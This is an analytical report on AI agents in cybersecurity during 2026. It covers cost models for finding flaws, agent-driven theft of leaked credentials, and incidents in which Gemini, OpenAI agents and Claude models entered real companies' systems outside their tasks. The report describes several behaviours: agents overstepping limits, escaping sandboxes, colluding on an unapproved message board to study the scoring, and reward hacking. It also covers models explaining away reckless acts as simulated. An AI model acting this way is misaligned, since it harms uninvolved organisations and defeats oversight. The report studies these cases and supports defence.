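In October 2026, an agent from the security company Reflectiz got past the login of an insurer's live website during an authorised test. The Hacker News' *An AI Agent Found a Critical OTP Bypass in Production* (2026) reports that the agent had a one-time code sent to its own inbox. This shows that an agent can find a login flaw in a working service, not only in a benchmark. But the account comes from a company that sells the agent, and one success doesn't show how often it fails.

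The cost of a search varies widely. Carlini and colleagues searched OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, a thousand times for under $20,000, or less than $20 a run on average. The runs produced several dozen findings, so each finding cost hundreds of dollars. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but they could not have known in advance which run would find it.

Cheaper searches can find some of the same flaws. flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026), a sceptical briefing for company boards, cites a two-minute run that cost $0.75 and produced eight findings, two of which matched flaws Anthropic had showcased. The run did not build attacks on the flaws, which is often harder than finding them. The briefing advises companies to judge such tools by verified and fixed flaws rather than the number of findings. By that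 standard, Anthropic's evidence has improved since the spring, with 629 known patches by November.

### Software with few users

Cheap searches could change which programs are worth attacking. Under the cost model of Carlini, Nasr and colleagues from the previous section, an attacker who pays F to find a flaw and build the attack, and makes a profit of m per victim, needs more than

F ÷ m

victims. When finding a flaw takes an expert several months, only programs with many users are worth the effort. A booking system for a few hundred clinics or a membership program for sports clubs may have stayed safe because nobody bothered to look.

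The table shows this for a program with 500 possible victims and an assumed profit of $50 from each. The highest cost is an assumed figure for expert work. The middle cost is the upper limit for Anthropic's OpenBSD search, and the lowest is the upper limit for one of its attacks on a known flaw in Linux.

| Cost of flaw and attack | Victims needed to break even | Result with 500 victims |
|---|---|---|
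| $100,000 | 2,000 | Loss of $75,000 |
| $20,000 | 400 | Gain of $5,000 |
| $2,000 | 40 | Gain of $23,000 |

A small login program could be cheaper to search than an operating system, since it has less code and fewer people have checked it. But the model again leaves out the cost of turning an account into money, and a flaw such as the May zero-day is useless without passwords. The attacker may also be unable to read the code, because many small services run only on their owner's server. An outsider has to test them through the web page, while the owner can give an AI model the full source code.

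That access is one reason to think defenders can run the same search first. Carlini and colleagues point out that fuzzing did help attackers, as people had feared, but is now a standard defence. They expect language models to favour defenders in the long run too, although attackers could have the advantage during the transition. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. It had found less than a tenth as many in a previous version with an earlier Claude model.

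Searching for flaws before an attacker does helps only if the owner fixes the ones found. Suppose a program has ten login flaws, and each search has a 90 per cent chance of finding each flaw, independently of other searches. The owner searches some number of times, then an attacker searches once.

| What the owner does | Attacker's chance of finding an open flaw |
|---|---|
| Searches once, fixes everything found | 61% |
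| Searches three times, fixes everything found | 0.9% |
| Searches three times, fixes half of what is found | 99.7% |

Repeated searches protect the owner almost completely if the owner fixes every flaw found, but hardly at all if half go unfixed. A model that misses a flaw once is more likely to miss it again, so real searches are not independent, and more of them help the owner less than the table suggests. However, an attacker with the same model will also tend to miss the flaws that the owner missed.

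Flaws in open-source software have been fixed much more slowly than they have been found. The table compares the dashboard's totals from November with those from May, which VPN Central's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws* gives.

| Anthropic's reports to open-source projects | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
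| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number without a known patch tripled. Some of those reports were recent, and some may be false, since 3,225 of the 5,087 had gone to developers without an outside check. Still, several developers told Anthropic they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies that own their code can patch it faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning product used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

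The reply is weakest for the small programs that the argument is about, because they often have neither a paid security team nor many volunteers. A model can also draft the repair, but someone must check that it closes the flaw without locking out legitimate users. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* used a functional test written separately for each flaw, because the projects' own tests rarely covered the login roles and operations involved.

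Releasing a patch also reveals to attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview choose 40 known Linux flaws that looked exploitable, and it built working attacks for more than half. Criminals seem to be automating this step too. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google found an AI framework exploiting patched flaws without human input, and *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) confirms that the attacks were real. A company that runs a service on its own servers can protect every user with one update, but when organisations install programs such as Craft CMS and Rocket.Chat themselves, accounts remain exposed until each organisation installs the update.

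## Collecting exposed credentials with AI agents

An attacker who finds a working password or key doesn't need to guess one or exploit a software flaw. People put passwords in emails, and programmers leave keys in code that anyone can read. Criminals have searched for such credentials for years. In 2026, investigators caught several groups using AI agents to do this. The agents can find a key, work out what it opens and log in with it, sometimes within minutes.

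### Where working credentials lie

Programmers are supposed to keep API keys and similar credentials, called secrets, in a protected store. A programmer in a hurry may instead type a key into the code, and if the code is public on GitHub, anyone can copy the key.

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets, counted 28.65 million new ones in public GitHub code during 2025, 34 per cent more than in 2024. The figure comes from Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), an article that GitGuardian sponsored. It includes all the secrets the company found, whether or not they worked.

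Deleting a key from the code does little good, because the project's history keeps earlier versions of the file that still contain it. The key works until someone revokes it.

Attackers also steal credentials from private computers with infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords, keys and session tokens. In November 2026, someone added an infostealer to two releases of Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026). It collected cloud keys from the computers of developers who installed either release, even if they never used it. The toolkit gets about 190,000 downloads a month, but far fewer people may have been affected because the site that distributes it quarantined both releases.

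Mailboxes contain passwords too, for instance when someone emails a colleague the login for a shared account. A thief who gets into a mailbox must find these among thousands of other messages, and a language model is much better at this than older tools.

### What a language model adds to the search

An ordinary scanner searches for patterns, such as a known prefix followed by 20 random characters, or the word "password" followed by a colon. It would miss the password in an email that reads, "You can get into the shared folder with bluebird, same as last year," because "bluebird" is an ordinary word. A language model can use the rest of the sentence to identify it as a password.

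Carlini and colleagues measured the difference on the Enron emails, about half a million messages from 150 employees. They compared language models with Google's Sensitive Data Protection, which companies use to find confidential data in their own files.

| | Standard tool | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords found | Slightly more than 300 | Over 600 |
| Precision | Just under 70% | Over 95% |
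| Cost of processing all the emails | $1.50 | $60 to $100 |

If the counts include only real passwords, the standard tool also raised about 130 false alarms and the model about 30. These matter to an attacker because each false password he tries produces a failed login that the site may notice.

The model cost at least 40 times as much, but the amounts are small. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a thief should prefer the model if a password is worth more than $0.40 to him, assuming that filtering out false positives costs nothing. Spread over the 150 employees, the cost is 40 to 67 cents per person, for an average of four passwords each. These prices are for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two cheap models that are now well out of date.

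Enron's employees wrote these emails around 2000, and people may put fewer passwords in their email today. The emails have also long been public, so the models had probably seen them in training, which could have made the passwords easier to recognise.

Unlike the Enron models, which only read text, an agent can also decide where to look next and try out the credentials it finds. GitGuardian tested such an agent using ARTEX, an open-source program for running AI agents that attack computer systems. Its researchers hid nine credentials in a simulated code project, some of them in old versions and side branches, and gave the agent no secret scanner. Help Net Security reports that the agent found eight of the nine in every run in which it investigated the project. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the researchers asked only for a general security assessment and did not mention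 credentials.

The test used one small simulated project, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed in real code, and the result excludes any runs in which the agent did not investigate. The model also declined to use the credentials, so the test ended once it had found them, but attackers using other models have gone further.

### Google's six-hour case

On 8 September 2026, Google described an intrusion in which an attacker used AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that investigators at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, traced the intrusion to someone who was probably after money.

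The attacker chose the method and broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built the agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents did the long, repetitive work of scanning for flaws and collecting credentials. They also handled errors and changed their network addresses without an operator.

According to CyberInsider, Google's researchers found the case significant because of how fast and independently the agents applied existing hacking techniques. Google saw no new technique in the case.

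### From a code search to a key store in five minutes

ARTEX appeared on GitHub in July 2026. Its developer said it was for authorised security testing, but attackers were using it within weeks. The operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and a planning agent breaks it into tasks. Other agents carry out the tasks and record what they learn, which the planning agent uses to choose the next tasks.

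On 5 November, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reported that attackers were using ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets. An application secret lets a program log in to a company's cloud systems under its own name, with whatever permissions the company has given it.

In one case, an agent found an application's secret in public code, logged in as that application and started taking data from Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft service in which companies store their other keys and passwords. The agent reached this point five minutes after it began searching. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the service's interface, but corrected requests succeeded about 28 seconds later. A simple script would have stopped at that error unless its author had foreseen it.

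Accounts of the case differ. Help Net Security says the agent needed no human help with the correction, whereas Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) says only that Microsoft presents such sequences as signs of adaptive problem-solving. Most reports name ARTEX as the program involved, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed the five-minute case only to agentic software in general.

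Infobae also notes that the five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average. Other intrusions took longer. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes one that started from an unused cloud key and reached about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected it.

### The FBI alert and the scale of the attacks

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) warns that some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill run complex attacks. ARTEX has no model of its own. On the attackers' installations that investigators examined, the most common models were from DeepSeek's Flash family, which are cheap and showed no visible safeguards when a request claimed to be for security testing. A refusal by one model, as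 in GitGuardian's test, gives little protection because attackers can use another.

The three-hour figure probably doesn't describe a search for exposed keys. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) gives the same time for a group that tried passwords against many Microsoft 365 accounts and caused more than 151,000 failed logins. A site can notice that many failures, but a login with a leaked key causes none and looks like normal application activity.

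The alert is less reliable on the number of victims. It says that a compromise of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a backup storage service, enabled access to more than 2,250 customers' cloud environments. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, which summarises the same alert, mentions only attempted logins to those environments. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) also reports attempts, citing Microsoft's findings, so the weaker claim is probably right.

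The same article reports that the security company CrowdStrike saw a group linked to China use ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had got in and continued their work at only nine of them, or less than 5 per cent.

### Stolen keys that pay for the next theft

Amazon got an unusually direct view of one campaign through its decoys, which are fake services that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Some of the decoys imitated services that provide access to language models, and the requests sent to them contained notes on the agents' targets and orders. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* says that the campaign began on 3 October and that Amazon disrupted it on 5 November.

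The agents looked for AI applications exposed to the internet, took the keys those applications used to pay for language models, and checked whether each key worked. They added working keys to a shared pool and used it to pay for the model requests needed to find more keys. In the cost model from the earlier sections, the attacker's cost per target falls almost to zero because the victims pay for these requests.

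The operators of one credential theft campaign also told the agents to grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could reach. A pattern scanner cannot do this, because the key to an abandoned hobby project may look the same as the key to a company's customer database. An attacker who relied on a scanner would have to sort thousands of keys by hand. Amazon stressed that the attackers had not necessarily breached every target in the records.

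### What people still did

The four best-described cases divide the work in different ways.

| Case | What people did | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Google's six-hour case | Broke in and wrote the instructions | Scanned, collected credentials, dealt with errors |
| Microsoft's five-minute case | Presumably set the goal | Found the secret, logged in, corrected failed requests, took data |
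| Amazon's decoy records | Set the order of countries, the priorities and the exclusions | Found exposed applications, took keys, tested and pooled them |
| CrowdStrike's 200 targets | Steered the agents at key decisions | Carried out much of the work between those decisions |

People chose theft as the agents' goal in three of these cases, and almost certainly in the fourth. By contrast, the agents in the next section, including one running on Google's Gemini, used credentials that nobody had told them to use.

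Google's researchers consider the current use of such programs unsophisticated but effective, according to Help Net Security. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX, the agentic AI framework* (2026) similarly describes attackers using ARTEX to speed up work they already did. Unsophisticated methods are enough when the key is in public code, and the agents mainly help by letting attackers check every key with little effort.

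### How long a leaked key works

More than 64 per cent of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026. If the revocation rate was constant, owners revoked only about one in eight of the remaining keys each year. Owners actually did somewhat better than this, because the sample excluded keys revoked before the first test. GitGuardian also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells a remedy. But these old keys matter even if Carlini and colleagues are wrong about falling prices, because an agent can already read a four-year-old file as easily as a new one.

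Thieves can use stolen logins well before most owners react. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) summarises a report by the security vendor Huntress on a campaign that compromised 97 Microsoft 365 accounts at 79 organisations over about ten weeks. The attackers captured session tokens, partly through relay pages like those described earlier, and sometimes used them within minutes. In several organisations, they replaced the owners' second factor with their own, often within hours.

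A simple calculation shows why the time to revocation matters so much. Suppose that attackers search the place where a key has leaked *r* times a day on average, at random moments, and that any search finds the key. If the key works for *w* days after the leak, the probability that an attacker finds it in time is

P = 1 − e^(−r × w).

The search rates in the table are assumptions, chosen to show what happens if agents make searching ten times as frequent.

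| Time until the key stops working | One search a day | Ten searches a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| 1 hour | 4.1% | 34% |
| 1 day | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 week | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Revoking leaked keys within a day gives a company some protection if attackers search for them occasionally, but almost none if they search frequently. Many companies change their systems only once a week, which is too slow in either case.

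### Scanning, short-lived keys and revocation

A company can prevent some leaks by scanning code before it becomes public. The scanner checks each change on the programmer's computer or as it reaches the code-sharing site, and blocks any change that appears to contain a key. This is the best time to catch a key, because it has not yet entered the project's history.

Infobae explains that GitHub automatically searches the full history of public projects, including side branches and discussions, for leaked keys at no charge. Companies also need to scan their private code, chat systems and support tickets, where an intruder would look next. They can use a language model to find passwords in ordinary sentences, although this gives the model, or the company that runs it, access to all those messages.

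Keys that expire quickly protect the company even when no scanner finds the leak. Eric Paulsen of Coder, a company that sells development software, recommends in Help Net Security that the credentials used for building software expire within the hour. An agent that finds such a key in an old file can't use it, though one that finds it within minutes still can. Better still, some cloud services can recognise an application by where it runs and issue temporary credentials automatically, so programmers have no lasting key to leak.

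Short-lived keys offer little protection if the attacker controls the machine that requests new ones. The program hidden in Microsoft's toolkit requested new tokens from cloud services as well as copying stored ones, although the security company StepSecurity had no confirmation that it received any new tokens. The owner of such a machine would have had to replace the stored keys, rebuild the machine and check what it was allowed to request.

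When a company revokes an exposed key, every program that used it needs the new one. To revoke keys quickly, the company must know in advance which programs use each key. It can then automate the replacement instead of waiting for a person to approve it. Giving each key only the permissions its program needs limits the damage before the key is revoked.

After revoking the key, the company has to look for anything the intruder created while the key still worked, such as new keys, accounts or permissions. The owner of a personal account has to do the same. In the campaign that Trent describes, resetting the password did not remove the devices and second factors that the attackers had registered, so they could have kept access to an account if its owner changed only the password.

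## AI agents that entered real systems outside their task

Criminals directed the agents in the previous section. In several other incidents in 2026, AI agents used passwords, tokens and software flaws to enter real systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Most of these agents were taking security tests and had been told to break into something, but people disagree about why they went on to other targets.

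### How training can reward a found password

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. If the program checks only whether the model finished the task, the score doesn't depend on how the model did it.

Suppose the task is to fetch a record from a database. The intended route is to repair a broken program that has permission to read the database, and the model manages this in 20 per cent of attempts. It can also log in with an administrator's password that somebody left in a file, which works 90 per cent of the time. Both routes earn the same reward. If *p* is the share of attempts that use the password, and each round of training simply imitates the successful attempts, the share in the next round is

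p′ = 0.9p ÷ (0.9p + 0.2(1 − p)).

| Round of training | Attempts that use the password |
|---|---|
| Start | 5% |
| 1 | 19% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 4 | 96% |

The model only had to try other people's passwords occasionally to learn to use them, without anyone teaching it to. Real training changes a model more gradually, but it also makes this behavior more likely.

Penalising password logins helps only if a monitor catches enough of them. If it detects a share *q* of the logins and cancels their reward, the password route earns a reward in 0.9 × (1 − *q*) of attempts. That falls below the intended route's 20 per cent only when *q* exceeds 78 per cent, so the habit of using the password still grows if the monitor catches half of the logins. If the program cannot be repaired, the intended route never succeeds and every rewarded attempt uses the password.

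Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. A model could learn it narrowly, as a trick for one exercise, or broadly, as a willingness to do whatever gets a task finished. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on this question, in which the company trained a model on 80 of its own training environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, the isolated system meant to contain it, and attacked other companies' simulated systems. In a later, simplified simulation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while eight of Anthropic's production models never did.

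Normal training runs contain some of the same material as those 80 environments, though in a far less concentrated form. When Anthropic reviewed its environments in April, it flagged more than 10 per cent of them for faults such as broken tasks and exploitable scoring. In about one in 4,000 training episodes, Claude Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Some of the tasks in those episodes had no working solution, and Anthropic reports that the model's attempts included guessing large numbers of passwords.

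Anthropic's classifier flagged Mythos 5 for mild forms of arguing its way around rules in 3.4 per cent of episodes early in training and 2.0 per cent late in training. If training had simply rewarded such reasoning, it should have become more common. The company suspects that reward hacking explains much of the difference between its models, but it found no single cause for what Mythos 5 did.

### Telling a habit from a mistake

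An agent that enters the wrong company's system may have learned to ignore limits or may have misunderstood where they were. The record of a single run can look the same in both cases.

One way to tell whether an agent made a mistake or acted from a learned habit is to change what it knows. Researchers can edit the record of a run so that the target is plainly real or off limits, then let the model continue from that point many times. A mistaken agent should stop once it has the right information, while one with a learned habit should be more likely to continue. Researchers can also check the direction of the errors, since honest mistakes should sometimes make an agent stop too early, not only too late. A habit should also appear in ordinary programming work, where nobody has told the agent to attack anything, and should become more or less common when developers change the training.

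The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence. A model can write that a target is fictional without that having determined what it did next.

### Gemini in May

In May, Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for AI developers, gave Google's Gemini a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Gulf News' *Password guessing, leaked logins let Google AI breach unintended targets* describes two errors in the setup: the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the test system was connected to the internet.

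In one run, Gemini guessed passwords until one let it into a real company's system. In two others, it used working logins it found in public repositories. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that these logins belonged to other companies, so Gemini entered the systems of three companies in all. Google said the model stopped each time after it identified where it was. Gemini reportedly retrieved no information, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026).

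TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing* reports that Irregular told Google about the incidents in late July. The public learned of them only in September, after The Wall Street Journal questioned Google. Google said it had informed the three businesses and federal authorities. It did not name the version of Gemini but said it was not the latest.

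### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents also entered systems outside their tasks. Engadget reports that in May they hacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby language. In June, an OpenAI agent acted outside its task on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

The largest case followed in July, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in an environment it had sealed off from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting a zero-day and then entered Hugging Face's production systems, which serve real users. Unlike in the Gemini case, the agents had no open connection and had to break out of the test environment before they could reach the company.

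METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that these agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. This behaviour fits the reinforcement explanation, since reinforcement training depends on scores. It doesn't prove that explanation, because an agent might study the scoring for other reasons.

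The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, moved to contain them, and disclosed its role the next day. About 500 agents had stayed out of the attack, but this did not stop the others.

### Four Claude incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. On 9 September it added a fourth (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). The first search had missed a batch of records. A wider search of about 481 million records found no further case as serious.

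All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular had built. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, which was false, and did not state which systems it could attack.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model entered | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | An outsider's machine that was open to it, where it found a password in a file and used it to gain administrator access | It used up its token budget |
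| Claude Opus 4.7 | It failed to solve the task and found a real company with almost the same name as the target | The company's user database | The company's server stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan relied on a public software registry, and its connection led to the real one | A security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Other organisations' servers and cloud accounts | It recognised a real company and stopped |

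Opus 4.7 did this in four runs. In the most aggressive one, it downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted an account. It described the website as real in its written reasoning, but treated the company as part of the exercise because it could reach the site from the test network and the names matched.

Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious program under a name that the fictional company's staff were due to install. To register with PyPI, the public store for Python software, it needed an email address, and most email providers required a phone number. It tried and failed to get money for one, but eventually found a free email provider that PyPI accepted. Fifteen real systems installed the program before PyPI removed it about an hour later. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new software. One system leaked its credentials, and Mythos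 5 used them to enter the security company's database.

The early Opus 4.6 case, from January, is in some ways the mildest. The model recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end it. When that failed, it tried seven more times and, between attempts, looked for other ways to finish.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The total includes every run in which Anthropic thought internet access was possible, and many of those runs probably had no access, so this is not the rate at which Claude misbehaves when it has the chance.

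### A token for Georgia's vote counts

The next disclosure concerned ordinary work rather than a security test. On 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude had worked around token and payment barriers to reach data, in some cases on US government websites, which Anthropic did not name. On 25 October, *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) identified one of the websites as belonging to the state of Georgia.

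Anthropic was using Claude internally to collect public data for a statistics project. Cybernews' *Claude randomly accessed voter data in US state Georgia* explains that the model found an old version of a state agency's website that issued access tokens to visitors. Without being asked, Claude requested a token and retrieved total vote counts that the state normally sells. Anthropic says Claude did not reach the voter registration system or individual voters' records.

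It isn't clear how much of a barrier Claude got past. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Bypassed Georgia Vote Data Paywall Without Human Authorisation* reports that state officials confirmed the bypass, but Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026) reports that they disputed it, saying the information was available free through the state's public Data Hub. If so, Claude got no information that a visitor couldn't have had, though it still obtained a credential that its task didn't call for.

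The Georgia case matters mainly because Claude got around an access restriction to finish a routine task, and less because of what it took. In September, Anthropic had written that the behaviour in the four test incidents was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This case does not refute that, because it is much milder than those incidents.

### What happened when Anthropic changed the evidence

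In its September assessment, Anthropic ran the editing test described above on the first three incidents. It gave the models different information at key moments and counted what they did next. For Opus 4.7, it measured how often the model took any action against the real company, even if the model only read the company's pages.

| Change to the record | Replays with action against the company |
|---|---|
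| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The model behaved very differently when given proof that it lacked permission, but proof that the company was real made no difference because the model had already accepted that. This is roughly what a mistake about scope would produce, although the model made little effort to avoid the mistake, raising the question of permission in only 1.5 per cent of replays.

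Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to excuse. In replays of the point where it was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real about 11 per cent of the time, rising to 88 per cent when it had stronger evidence of a real internet. It acted outside the test system in about 45 per cent of replays either way. It also judged evidence poorly while pursuing the task. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output by itself, the copies classed 79 per cent of the pieces as likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly classed output that way at about 1 per cent of its steps.

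One result does favour the idea of a mistake. When a line in the record stated outright that the server was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the program by its original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. One could argue that the weaker clues were compatible with a very good simulation, and that the model stopped when it saw one that wasn't.

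That defence is weakened because a small chance of attacking real people seldom made the model more careful. When Mythos 5 admitted such a chance and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or cut back in only 7 per cent.

Reminders about scope also wore off quickly. An instruction to leave all other systems alone stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. The original run lasted nearly 1,900 actions.

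Anthropic praised the internal research model in July for stopping by itself, but it rarely stopped in replays. When replays began at the point where the model recognised a real company, it backed off within ten turns only 5.5 per cent of the time. It always backed off when the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real. It also gave up every time within four turns of losing its target when it had permission to abandon a broken task without penalty, which suggests that having no permitted way to quit contributed to the attack.

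Anthropic also looked for the behaviour outside security exercises, using simulated programming, data and system-administration tasks that a model could complete only by testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox.

| Model | Tried to leave the sandbox | Severe harm in a simulated capture-the-flag exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% | 31% |
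| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 33% |

The first column is good evidence that AI agents can enter real systems without being ordered to attack anything. The second probably overstates how often models would do harm in a fixed exercise, because the program running the simulations tried to provoke them. Every model that did severe harm in these simulations had also written that its surroundings were at least partly fake, which they were.

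Anthropic made these judgements about its own models and used other language models for much of the counting. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

### AISI's measurements

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a security test. AISI counted 19 such actions in 122 runs, so at most about 16 per cent of runs contained one.

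Anthropic confirms that AISI deliberately gave the model internet access, so a false statement about access, like the one that confused matters in Irregular's exercises, can't explain these actions. However, the figure comes from a security test, which rewards persistence and encourages a model to work around obstacles. It is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would do this during an ordinary task such as sorting receipts.

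Mythos 5 also ran without its cyber safeguards, the filters that block hacking requests and actions in the public versions of Claude. Testers switch them off to find out what the model itself would do. Anthropic later ran such filters over the records of its first three incidents. They flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns in each, and a single flag is enough to end a session. A rate measured without safeguards is therefore good evidence of the model's tendencies but greatly overstates the danger from a protected product. It is more relevant to the testers and selected partners who use models with reduced safeguards.

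In its second measurement, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they install, as Mythos 5's malicious program did. The test was simulated, and OpenAI's cyber filters were off for Astra.

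The simulation meant that nobody could come to harm, but it also makes the result harder to interpret, because a model that treats its surroundings as fake is correct. The comparison between the two models has a further problem. The test counted completed attacks, so

P(completed) = P(attempted) × P(succeeded, if attempted).

The reported figures combine how often each model attempted the attack with how often its attempts succeeded, so they don't show whether newer models are more willing to attack. If both models attempted the attack in 40 per cent of runs, for example, success in 73 per cent of attempts for Astra and 16 per cent for Sol would produce the reported figures. Astra would then be more skilled but no more willing. Equal skill and a large difference in willingness could also produce the same figures. For people whose systems could be attacked, the combined figure matters most.

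### Mistaken identity, misalignment or weak passwords

Google doesn't regard the Gemini incidents as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. The company described them as "mistaken identity", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026). Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the model had "acted appropriately".

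The shared name and the open connection make this plausible for the first company. They explain less about the other two, if Engadget is right that the logins belonged to companies other than the one Gemini was looking for. Gemini also stopped only after it had logged in without authorisation. Three incidents are too few to show that it stops reliably, since a model that stopped only half the time would still have a one in eight chance of stopping in all three.

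Anthropic's change of mind is another reason to be cautious about Google's explanation. In July, Anthropic made much the same argument, calling its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, based on what the models had written about their surroundings. After running the replays, it said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on that basis. It now describes the incidents as two kinds of misaligned behaviour: reading the evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue, and recklessness. Gemini may have behaved better than Claude. But Google's claim that the model "thought" the websites were part of the test is the kind of claim that did not hold up when Anthropic examined its own incidents more closely, and the press reports mention no replays that would support it.

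Anthropic had already described a similar problem in its system card for Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and behaviour. The company noted that the model had taken reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that the model's internal activity indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive.

Others doubt that the agents did much by themselves. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes the firm's analysts, who say that neither the OpenAI nor the Anthropic break-ins would have happened without prompting and suspect that marketing played a part. The point about prompting is fair for the security tests, but it applies much less to the Georgia case, in which the prompt asked for statistics. Marketing is also a poor explanation for the September assessment, in which Anthropic withdrew its own more flattering account.

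Many security specialists consider these incidents a familiar problem. A column in SC Media argues that Gemini needed no new technique, since two of the three companies had left a working credential in public and the third had a password that a program could guess. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar treats the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as failures of containment and argues that long-established security basics still decide the outcome. The Claude incidents partly support this. Anthropic says its models used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, and neither of the two organisations it had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion.

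Poor password hygiene explains how the agents got in, but not why they tried. It also doesn't explain the Hugging Face case, where the agents needed an unknown software flaw to get out of their test. A company that owns an exposed account can fix its password hygiene, but not the agents' behavior. Revoking its published credentials prevents anyone from using them to get in, whether a criminal, a confused agent or a reckless one.

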